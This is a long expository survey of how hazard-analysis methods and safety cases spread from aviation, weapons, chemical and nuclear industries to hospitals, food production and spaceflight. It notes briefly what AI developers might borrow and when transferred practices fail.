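# How safety standards move between industries, and when the transfer fails

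## What moves when a safety practice changes industry

A safety practice is an established way of finding out how an activity could hurt people and preventing it, such as a checklist, a method of analysis, a standard or an inspectorate. Many practices spread from the industry that developed them, the source industry, to others, the receiving industries. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have been the source of many practices, while railways, car makers and hospitals have adopted practices from elsewhere. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to do the same. In November 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute held a conference on these companies' safety rules, and the organisers asked how the companies could adapt best practices from other industries. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) drew on long experience with safety-critical software to respond in *Where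 AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*.

Industries can borrow safety practices in very different ways. *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* recounts that Boeing began writing checklists for pilots after a 1935 crash, in which the crew had taken off without releasing a lock on the aircraft's elevators. Some seventy years later, the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted a similar aid for surgery. In *Perspectives in quality*, Weiser, Haynes and colleagues (2010) describe how their team, which included a Boeing employee, studied the cockpit and wrote a short list that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses confirm aloud at three pauses in an operation.

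Car makers took their main safety standard for electronics from process plants. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gave the original work to its committee for industrial-process measurement and control, which produced *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), known as IEC 61508. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, such as a controller that closes a valve when pressure climbs too high. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted IEC 61508 to road vehicles in *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262. IEC 61508 was written for other industries to build on, whereas the WHO team had to work out for itself what to take from the cockpit.

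### The basic vocabulary

Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, and many definitions add damage to property and the environment. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in a given environment. A leaking petrol tank is a hazard wherever a spark might reach it. If the petrol ignites, the fire is the accident and the burns are the harm. The IEC's broader definition, "potential source of harm", doesn't mention the system's environment. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Terminology* warns that if a definition does include the environment, a loose reading makes even a routine flight a hazard, because any aircraft might meet a storm.

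Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same chapter puts an individual's chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 a year. The IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and what people accept varies. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that societies seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. A receiving industry can therefore copy a method of estimating risk, but it still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

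Electropedia's *failure* (2017), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". Under this definition, equipment that does exactly what a bad requirement specifies has not failed.

Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being safe enough. It helps developers find their own mistakes, gives outside evaluators grounds for approving a system, and lets users know under what conditions they can trust it. A system can be safe without assurance, just as a bridge can be sound even if nobody has calculated its strength.

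A standard is a document in which a committee publishes agreed requirements for a product or a way of working. The IEC issues its standards as recommendations, and a company has to follow them only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

Narrow AI is a system trained for one specified task, such as detecting pedestrians. A general-purpose model can do many tasks that its developer did not specify, and other companies build it into their own products. The difference matters because a system's hazards depend on where it is used. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and examines software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. The developer of a general-purpose model usually does not know which products it will be used in. The two categories can also overlap, since a company may put a general-purpose model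 into a narrow product instead of training a system for the purpose.

### Documents, methods and institutions

What moves between industries may be a document, a method or an institution. Documents move most easily, because a committee can rewrite a standard for its own sector and a hospital can print a checklist. A method is a way of analysing a system, and people have to learn it. In failure modes and effects analysis, for example, a team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail and what would follow. *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?* (Macrae and Stewart, 2019) reports that hospitals imported this method almost wholesale. The method takes considerable expertise, although it looks simple, and reviews suggest that staff do not always apply it consistently or well.

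An institution is a body with staff, money and powers, such as a regulator, an accident investigator or a confidential reporting scheme. England created the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2017 and took its aims directly from railways, shipping and aviation. Its investigators look for causes across the whole health system and leave it to others to assign blame. Macrae and Stewart argue that keeping these two jobs separate requires strong legal protection for the information such a body collects.

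Safety documents often move to a new industry without the institutions that made them work. An American airline may change the checklist that an aircraft manufacturer supplies, but the FAA typically requires it to send the revision back to the manufacturer, in case the airline has dropped something essential. Medicine has no equivalent of the manufacturer. Weiser and colleagues describe it as a community of peers, generally without a single authoritative source of procedures. Medicine also adopted incident reporting without enough people to act on the reports. England's national system was collecting more than two million reports a year by 2019, but hospitals had few of the trained investigators who turn reports into redesigned equipment in industries such as nuclear power.

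### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

Whether a rule prescribes a measure or sets a goal also affects what happens when it moves to another industry. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a one-metre rail at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over. A rail, a wall or a closed path might all meet that goal.

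Penny and colleagues, writing partly from inside the UK's aviation regulator, made several criticisms of prescriptive rules. Once an owner has put up a required rail, the owner has met the legal duty, so a later fall looks like the regulator's mistake. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, which may be useless or even dangerous for a new design, and they keep requiring what was best practice when they were written. Each of these problems is likely to get worse when a rule moves to an industry with a different history. Goal-based rules adapt better, but the owner must argue from evidence that the chosen solution works, and the regulator must be competent to reject a poor argument. If an industry adopts goal-based rules without such a regulator, owners can choose their own solutions without an effective check.

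Most regimes combine goals with prescriptive rules. The International Maritime Organization concluded in the 1990s that prescriptive rules were inadequate for new ship designs. Under IMO's *Goal-based standards*, classification societies, which set technical rules for ships, still write detailed requirements, and auditors check them against the goals. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* says that pure versions of either approach are rare and that few systematic comparisons exist, so the case for either rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

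The labels are also ambiguous. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* notes that people apply "performance-based" to rules that make a company analyse its risks and run a safety management programme. Such a rule leaves the choice of rail or wall open but dictates what managers must do. The framework puts rules that require a safety case in the same class. In a safety case, a company sets out step by step why its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, and backs each step with evidence.

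### Six assumptions behind borrowed practices

A safety practice works in its source industry partly because its assumptions are true there. Six assumptions recur, and any of them can be false in the industry that adopts the practice.

Engineers assume they can describe the system and its environment in advance. The designer of a boiler knows the highest pressure the burner can produce and sizes the relief valve for it. Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, starting with a description of the environment and of what the system must do in it. The search for hazards and the safety requirements that address them both depend on that description. Nuclear engineers limit the unknown by fixing a worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami, and designing for it. Hospitals are harder to describe. Macrae and Stewart report that systems for inpatient prescribing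 and for supplying theatre equipment have proved only about 80% reliable, so a team trying to improve a process may first have to create one.

Many standards also assume that harm comes from equipment failing, as when a burst brake line sends a car through a junction, and not from equipment working as intended. ISO 26262 accordingly covers only hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. The fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes do not fit this assumption well. Although a sensor had failed, the flight-control software that pushed the nose down in response, called MCAS, met its requirements, which had not dealt with that fault. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this typical. They trace every modern aircraft accident of this kind to the requirements rather than to a system that departed from them.

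Evidence from past use or testing is useful only if it represents future behaviour. An engineer can learn something about a new bearing from one that has run for a year on a test rig, if both come from the same production line and carry the same load. ISO allows an argument that a part is "proven in use" if its design and conditions of use are the same as, or very close to, those of a part already in service. Even when conditions match, Penny and colleagues say that tests alone are not convincing for a mean time before failure beyond about 100,000 hours, or eleven years. The strongest claim that IEC 61508 permits for a system in continuous use is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, which is ten thousand times longer, so it must also be supported by analysis and argument.

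Designers who install two safeguards usually count on them to fail independently. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. If the pumps share a power supply that is dead once in 1,000 attempts, both fail at least once in 1,000, which is ten times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. ISO gives the example of two temperature sensors that trigger a shutdown when their readings differ by 5 °C. If both drift the same way, they don't trigger it. An engineer who repeats a mistake can also be a common cause, so some aircraft manufacturers forbid one engineer to do the same maintenance task on both engines of certain aircraft.

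Many safety practices rely on trained operators. A crane driver, for example, holds a licence and can read a load chart. Bloomfield and Rushby note that guidance on human error typically covers such operators, but AI developers must also consider the general public, including people who use a product in ways its makers never imagined. Aviation combines training with oversight. One pilot flies while the other is responsible for catching errors, and examiners make random checks on both. Weiser and colleagues found that surgeons have less formal oversight, and that a steeper hierarchy in operating theatres gives their co-workers little opportunity to correct them.

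Finally, an independent body has the expertise and powers to enforce the practice. For example, a boiler inspector who does not work for the owner can order the boiler out of service. Without such a body, the company that benefits from a favourable safety argument is the only one judging it.

### What would count as success

A transfer succeeds if people in the receiving industry suffer less harm because of it. It partly succeeds if the industry adopts the practice but nobody has shown an effect on harm. It fails if it leads people to believe a system is safer than it is and to relax other precautions.

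An industry's adoption of a safety practice doesn't show that it works. A law may require the practice, customers may want a certificate, or companies may copy one another. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI companies without a safety framework to feel pressure to follow existing ones rather than think the issues through. The number of completed forms is also weak evidence that a practice works. Macrae and Stewart judge that in healthcare, reporting incidents became almost an end in itself.

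Airlines evaluate checklists mostly by observing whether crews follow the steps. Because many in surgery doubted that a checklist would do any good, the WHO team also measured patient outcomes, which required substantially more data collection. Such measurements don't always isolate the checklist's effect. Weiser and colleagues cite an earlier checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. After hospitals introduced it together with team-building exercises, infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. This result supports the combination but doesn't show how much the checklist contributed.

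Rare accidents make the test even harder. A plant that averages one serious accident every 1,000 years has a 99% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and a plant ten times as dangerous still has a 90% chance. Ten years without an accident is therefore weak evidence of which plant is safer, though managers at both may credit their safety practices. The evidence in such industries has to be indirect. It can come from checking whether an analysis found hazards that designers then removed, and whether the assumptions behind the practice hold where it is now used.

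## Hazard analysis leaves weapons, spaceflight and chemical plants (1949 to the 2000s)

Methods for finding hazards before an accident were among the first safety practices to spread widely between industries. Engineers developed four of the best-known methods between 1949 and 1975 for weapons, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Each method requires a different kind of knowledge of the system, which largely determines where it can be used.

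### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's parts and works upwards. Histories usually trace it to a US military procedure of 1949, but an engineering foreword published by DSI International (2017) dates formal methods to the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry began to demand them.

The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) describes how military contractors should carry out this analysis. Analysts first define what the system must do in each phase of its mission, in what environment and for how long, and what counts as a failure. They diagram how the parts depend on one another. Then they consider whether each part could operate too early, not operate when needed, work intermittently, fail to stop, or lose some or all of its output.

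For each of these failure modes, the analysts trace the effect on the part, the assembly around it and the whole system. If a missile's fuel valve sticks open, for example, fuel keeps flowing, the engine burns too long and the missile overshoots. The analysts put the failure in one of four severity categories, from death or loss of the weapon down to an unscheduled repair. They also record how the crew would notice the failure and what might compensate for it, and propose a change to the design.

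An FMEA therefore needs a design that someone can break down into parts with known ways of failing. Analysts normally assume that only one part has failed, although they add a second failure if nobody could detect the first. This makes the method good at finding single points of failure but weaker at finding combinations of failures. The 1980 standard does not apply to software. In the standard's foreword, the Department of Defense acknowledges that FMEA had done little to improve designs, mainly because contractors did it too late or in isolation from the designers.

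### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis works down from a known hazard to its causes, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). Ericson (1999) says H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed the technique for the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile.

The US Air Force wanted to know how likely a Minuteman missile was to launch by accident. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, puts that event at the top of a tree and divides its causes into three branches. A fault could start the launch sequence, random failures could produce the launch events without the sequence starting, or the sequence could start partway through after random failures had completed the earlier steps. Analysts then divide each branch until they reach failures whose probability they can support with data.

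Logic gates join the branches. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, so analysts can add their probabilities to get an approximate total if they are small. An AND gate means all the causes must occur, so analysts multiply the probabilities if the causes are independent. Suppose a launcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a false signal in a year, and a safety switch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stuck closed when the signal arrives. If a launch requires both, its probability is 1 in 10 million a year. A common-cause failure, such as damage to a shared cable that produces both faults, would make that figure far too low.

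Before starting a fault tree, analysts must know which event they want to prevent, how the system works and how often its parts fail. Boeing also told its contractors to assume that failures were random and that the system was "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". Random failures come from wear or chance and have a measurable rate, while systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or use and recur whenever the same conditions do. Boeing's ground rules gave the contractors no way to quantify the risk from a mistaken requirement.

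Boeing later adopted fault trees in aircraft design. An aircraft, like a missile, has a documented design and parts with recorded failure rates, so it meets the method's main requirements.

### HAZOP

A chemical plant can become dangerous even if no part breaks, for instance when an operator adds a liquid at the wrong time. The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is therefore a search for departures from what the designer intended. It came from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was having trouble with larger plants. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that ICI abandoned one such plant within six months of starting it up.

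In the early 1960s, three people at ICI met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a phenol plant, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). The company tested a developed version of the method in 1968 and first helped teach it to outsiders in 1974. That year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and the first course was fully booked.

A HAZOP team includes people who design and people who run the plant. They divide the plant's drawings into sections, such as a pipe or a vessel, and state what each section is meant to do. Then they combine guide words with properties such as flow, temperature and pressure. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard guide words. The table applies them to a line that carries treated cooling water to a reactor.

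| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | No water reaches the reactor |
| More | The pressure is too high |
| Less | Too little water flows |
| As well as | The water carries oil |
| Part of | The water arrives without its corrosion inhibitor |
| Reverse | Liquid flows back from the reactor |
| Other than | The line carries a different liquid |
| Late | The water arrives after the reaction has begun to overheat |

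For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, considers the existing safeguards and recommends changes. This requires accurate drawings, equipment specifications and calculations of how much material and energy enter and leave the process. The team also needs a clear statement of the design intent, because without one it can't identify a deviation. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the orderly procedure can mislead people into thinking they have covered everything.

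HAZOP moved easily to offshore oil production in the late 1970s because much of the equipment resembled that of a chemical plant. It was harder to apply to drilling, because the original method examined a plant running steadily, whereas a drilling crew carries out many separate operations. Crawley describes a similar problem on land, where teams often studied batch chemical plants as if they ran continuously. These teams probably missed many hazards because they did not examine each step as a separate action.

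Once engineers had adapted HAZOP to drilling, they used it to find hazards. In a 1984 study of the Clyde platform in the North Sea, they found that gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, a vessel that removes gas from returning drilling mud, so the designers deepened the seal. A seal of this kind blew out during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Crawley believes the changes made on Clyde could have reduced the damage there, though this is one engineer's judgement in hindsight.

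### Probabilistic risk assessment

A fault tree gives the probability of one event. Nuclear regulators also wanted to know which accidents a reactor might have, how likely each was and how many people it might harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attempted to answer all three questions. The University of Idaho's *Fault trees* credits this study with formalising fault trees as part of a risk assessment.

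Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and draw an event tree that branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. They use fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails once in 100 such breaks, and the containment building fails in one in ten of the resulting meltdowns. This sequence would release radioactive material about once in a million years. The analysts then model where the material would go and whom it would harm, and combine the results for all the sequences.

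A probabilistic risk assessment requires a nearly complete list of initiating events, as well as failure rates for equipment, error rates for operators and an account of how safeguards depend on one another. Any accident sequence the analysts leave out counts as zero risk.

The 1975 study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of how often a core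 would melt, because it had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk.

### The priority number

Car makers added a simpler calculation to FMEA. They score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Teams usually address the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

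A failure that could kill someone might have a severity of 9, an occurrence score of 2 and a detection score of 3, which gives a priority number of 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. A minor fault with a severity of 3, an occurrence score of 6 and a detection score of 4 would get 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 and rank higher.

This calculation can't establish whether a frequent minor fault deserves priority over a rare serious one, because the result depends on arbitrary labels. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. Labelling the top two severity grades 20 and 30 instead of 9 and 10 would keep the grades in the same order, but the deadly failure would then score 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 and rank first.

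Bowles, in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), calls the method "seriously flawed" for this and related reasons. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain several of them. The priority number can take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000, and 24 combinations of scores produce 72. A one-point disagreement about severity changes the priority number by 64 if the other two scores are both 8, but by only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

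In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the priority number in their joint handbook with a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores. Some hospital teams have kept multiplying the scores. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes radiotherapy staff ranking failures by priority number, though it advises against comparing the numbers between groups.

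### FMEA in hospitals

Hospitals began using FMEA in the early 1990s. In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced its own version, which uses four-point scales and a decision tree to select the failures that need action. Its hospitals had completed hundreds of these analyses by 2009, according to PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* (2009). American hospital accreditors also required an FMEA or a similar analysis every year.

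None of this showed that two competent teams would reach the same conclusions. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested this with her supervisors, Franklin and Barber, in two teaching hospitals run by the same London health trust. They recruited two teams of seven, each with at least one senior doctor, one nurse and one pharmacist. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two intravenous antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team held four 90-minute meetings and used the same ground rules, start and end points, and ten-point scales.

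The teams drew similar maps of the process, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, even though Shebl sometimes matched one team's entry with several of the other's. She reports the overlap as 17% of the combined 100 entries, which is about a third of each team's list.

The teams disagreed even more about priorities. They didn't give the same priority number to any of the 17 failures they had both identified. One team scored a drug being out of stock at 16, while the other scored it at 210. The first team's scores ranged from 12 to 168 and the second's from 32 to 576. If the trust had decided to act on every failure scoring 168 or more, it would have addressed three from the first team and 34 from the second.

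The study compared only two teams on one process. One team had a laboratory manager and the other had four pharmacists, which may explain some of the differences in their lists. But a hospital that runs an FMEA also uses whichever staff are available. Shebl had planned to ask the teams to score the failures again later, but their members did not have time, so the study doesn't show how consistent each team's scoring was.

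The same team can also reach different scores by different procedures. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, compared averaging members' individual scores with agreeing on scores through discussion, and found that the two procedures ranked the same failures differently.

Shebl and colleagues also tested whether the antibiotic analyses matched what happened on the wards, since a reliable method could still be wrong. A researcher followed pharmacists and watched nurses prepare the drugs, and found that the teams had mapped the main steps correctly. The trust's incident database had 22 relevant reports from three years. Nine described failures that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. The teams also rated failures as more severe and more frequent than they appeared in the incident reports.

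The database is a poor measure of how often errors happen, since hospital staff report only a small share of them. Underreporting weakens the comparison of scores much more than it weakens the finding about missed doses. If a team overlooks a type of error already in its own hospital's records, its list is incomplete, however many other errors went unreported.

FMEA works best on equipment with a settled design and parts that engineers have tested under similar conditions. Hospital teams have to rely largely on memory and opinion, which they then turn into precise-looking scores. Shebl and colleagues recommend keeping the discussion of how care works and what could go wrong, but not relying on the scores alone to set priorities. The transfer has partly succeeded. Hospitals adopted the method widely and staff learned about one another's work, but these studies do not show that patients became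 safer.

### From astronauts' food to food law

Food producers borrowed the same engineering idea with better results. Around 1959 the American company Pillsbury began making food for astronauts with NASA and the US Army's laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts. Testing the finished food could not ensure it was safe enough. If one pack in 1,000 is contaminated, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no contaminated packs, and testing destroys the whole sample.

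Pillsbury instead adapted a form of failure analysis that the Army used for equipment into hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. A producer lists the biological, chemical and physical hazards at each step, then identifies the steps where control is essential. For each of these, it sets a measurable limit, monitors the process, plans what to do if the process goes outside the limit, keeps records and checks that the system works. A dairy, for example, may heat milk to 72 °C and hold it there for 15 seconds. If the temperature drops below 72 °C, a valve sends the milk back to be heated again.

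To start, a producer needs to know the steps of its process, the likely hazards and what controls them. Food scientists could often identify the controls from experiments on how heat, acid or salt affects microbes. A dairy doesn't have to guess a probability or multiply ranks, and an inspector can check its temperature records.

US regulators applied the approach to canned food in the 1970s. After contaminated hamburgers killed four children in 1993, the Department of Agriculture issued a rule in 1996 requiring HACCP in meat and poultry plants. The European Union extended similar duties to most food businesses from 2006.

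Infections did fall after the American rule was issued in 1996. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2002 that, in the areas it monitored, infections had declined between 1996 and 2001 by 35% for *Listeria*, 27% for *Campylobacter* and 15% for *Salmonella*. But the rule also introduced *Salmonella* limits and government testing, and other food safety measures changed during the same years, so the effect of HACCP can't be separated from the effects of these other changes.

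Results from poultry plants were also mixed. *Salmonella* appeared in about 20% of broiler chicken samples before the rule, 9% in 2000 and 16% in 2005, although the government had not designed this sampling to measure national trends. Raw chicken never goes through a step like pasteurisation that reliably kills the bacteria, so a plant can reduce contamination but not eliminate it. HACCP probably reduced harm, and the case for it is strongest for foods where producers have an effective control to monitor.

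### Risk numbers at NASA

NASA helped to create HACCP but was wary of calculating the risk of its own flights. *The Space Shuttle: A Case of Subjective Engineering* (Bell and Esch, 1989) recounts that an early calculation gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of landing people on the Moon and returning them safely. NASA managers feared the effect of publishing such numbers. The agency relied mainly on FMEA and lists of critical parts instead.

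On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th mission, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, compared estimates of the shuttle's reliability in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report.

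Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer who studied earlier rockets found 121 failures in about 2,900 flights, or roughly 1 in 24. He thought special care might reduce the figure to 1 in 100 for a rocket carrying people.

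The same gap appeared in estimates for the main engines. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put the chance of failure at about 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000.

FMEA had identified the joint as a hazard. In 1982 NASA classified it as a part with no effective backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, then issued a waiver that allowed flights to continue. Engineers later saw heat damage to the seals on several flights. Feynman objected that managers treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable, even though the design did not allow for any. The managers' figure looked like the result of a probabilistic risk assessment, but no comparable analysis or flight record supported it.

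NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. It adopted probabilistic risk assessment more seriously after Challenger, and its later reanalysis put the risk on early flights at roughly 1 in 10. Before the accident, the agency had borrowed the practice of stating risk as a number without the method needed to calculate it. The transfer failed because the low figure supported confidence that the evidence did not justify.

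### Hazards without a failed part

Other spacecraft accidents exposed a problem that better failure rates could not fix. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in 1999. Investigators concluded that a jolt from its unfolding legs had probably made sensors signal a landing, and that the software had then shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. In that account, no part failed, because the jolt was normal, the sensors detected it and the software followed its instructions.

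Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that older methods were unsuited to this kind of accident. They generally explain harm as a chain of failures, and their calculations need failure rates. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually contributes to an accident by doing what flawed requirements specify, as MCAS later did on the Boeing 737 MAX. HAZOP can uncover some of these cases because it examines deviations in a process, but Leveson wanted a method built around how people and software control a system.

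Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas set out its four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), and the lander can illustrate them:

1. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is the spacecraft, and one hazard is hitting the surface too fast.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The software commands the engines and receives signals from the leg sensors.
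3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command may be dangerous if it is missing, if it is given at all in some situation, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Shutting down the engines is unsafe while the lander is still high above the ground.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could happen. The software might mistake the movement of the legs for a landing, so designers could make it ignore earlier signals until the lander is close to the surface.

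Analysts can start STPA before they have a detailed design and complete it without failure rates, but they need to know which losses matter, who controls what and in which situations each command is dangerous. STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, so it can't replace a probabilistic assessment where a regulator asks for that estimate.

The evidence comparing STPA with older methods is mixed. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts using STPA have found the hazards identified by older methods as well as others, often involving software. They cite a trial by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute in which experts applied different methods to a nuclear plant's control system. Only the STPA analysts found a scenario that had occurred at a real plant and that no participant had been told about. This is stronger evidence than a longer list of hazards because it tests the methods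 against a known event, but it is a single case.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*. They applied both methods to a collision avoidance system for cars and got similar overall results. With each method, they found hazards from software errors and interactions between components, as well as from failed parts. A capable team can therefore use FMEA to find more than hardware failures. Neither comparison measured whether the choice of method led to fewer accidents.

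## The safety case spreads from nuclear sites to oil platforms, aircraft and hospitals (1965 to the 2020s)

A safety case is an explanation of why a plant is safe enough to run. Engineers can finish a HAZOP, a fault tree and an FMEA and still not know this, so the safety case combines the results with test records, maintenance plans and operating rules. In Britain the owner usually has to produce it, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. This duty first applied to nuclear sites and later to oil platforms, railways, military equipment and blocks of flats.

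### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, an argument that connects them, and the context in which the claims apply. For example, the owner of a paint factory might claim that its solvent tank will not overflow when a lorry refills it. The context is that the tank holds 50 cubic metres, a lorry brings at most 30, and only one lorry unloads at a time.

The owner supports this claim with two smaller ones. An operator reads the level gauge and turns a lorry away unless the tank has room for the full load. If the operator makes a mistake, a separate switch closes the inlet valve before the tank is full. Delivery logs are evidence for the first of these claims, and monthly tests of the switch and valve are evidence for the second. The argument is that the tank can overflow only if both safeguards fail during the same delivery.

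This argument still has a gap because it assumes that nothing can disable both safeguards at once and that solvent cannot enter the tank by another route. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call such assumptions side claims and want a safety case to state them and support them with evidence. A HAZOP of the pipework could support the assumption about other routes.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, credit the two common notations to the University of York and the consultancy Adelard, which developed the ideas behind them in the 1990s. In York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a "goal", the reasoning that divides it into smaller goals is a "strategy", and an item of evidence is a "solution", and there is also a symbol for context. Adelard's Claims-Arguments-Evidence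 (CAE) uses the three terms in its name.

A safety case report summarises the argument and evidence at one moment, but both must change whenever the plant does. An owner can have a report without a sound argument behind it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires owners to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test usually shortened to ALARP. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the test to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. The case established that an employer must take a precaution unless the money and effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 extended the principle across industry.

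Regulators divide risks into three regions. Some are so high that nobody may run the system, and some are so low that the owner need not reduce them further. The owner must reduce the risks in between until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Suppose an alarm would last 20 years and remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of one death. It would prevent 0.02 deaths on average. If the owner values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. An alarm costing £60,000 fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the owner would probably have to install it. The owner could refuse one costing £4 million, which is 100 times the benefit.

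The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises owners to follow their industry's good practice first and to use such calculations to supplement expert judgement. ALARP gives owners and regulators a shared question to argue about, but critics object that it accepts deaths someone could have prevented. British Rail, for example, calculated that installing a system to stop trains automatically across the whole network would cost far more than it was worth, and the decision not to install it everywhere drew heavy criticism.

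### From nuclear licensing to Piper Alpha

Histories of the safety case differ on where it began. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* gives Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, a central place and mentions nuclear licensing only in a footnote. Sujan and colleagues start with a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site in north-west England, which led Parliament to pass a licensing law in 1959 and revise it in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also dates the first formal use to nuclear power in 1965.

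The nuclear requirement therefore came more than twenty years before Cullen's inquiry. But the early cases may not have been arguments like the one for the solvent tank. Bloomfield and Rushby date the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the organisation of that argument into claims and evidence to the 1990s. Cullen carried an existing practice into another industry and explained what it was for.

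The safety case suits nuclear sites well. One licensed company controls the site and answers for its safety. The regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), employs specialists and publishes the principles they use to judge a case. Under ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, the company should have an adequate case before moving from one project stage to the next, from early design to decommissioning, and should review the plant's safety every ten years. A weak case can therefore stop a project while the company can still change the design. When Britain considered an American reactor design in the 1980s, a public inquiry lasting almost two years examined the safety case before construction.

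European law imposed a related duty on the chemical industry after a 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy, requiring safety reports from sites with major hazards. Offshore oil followed after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Cullen concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. The valve and the pump had separate paperwork, and nobody had linked the two sets.

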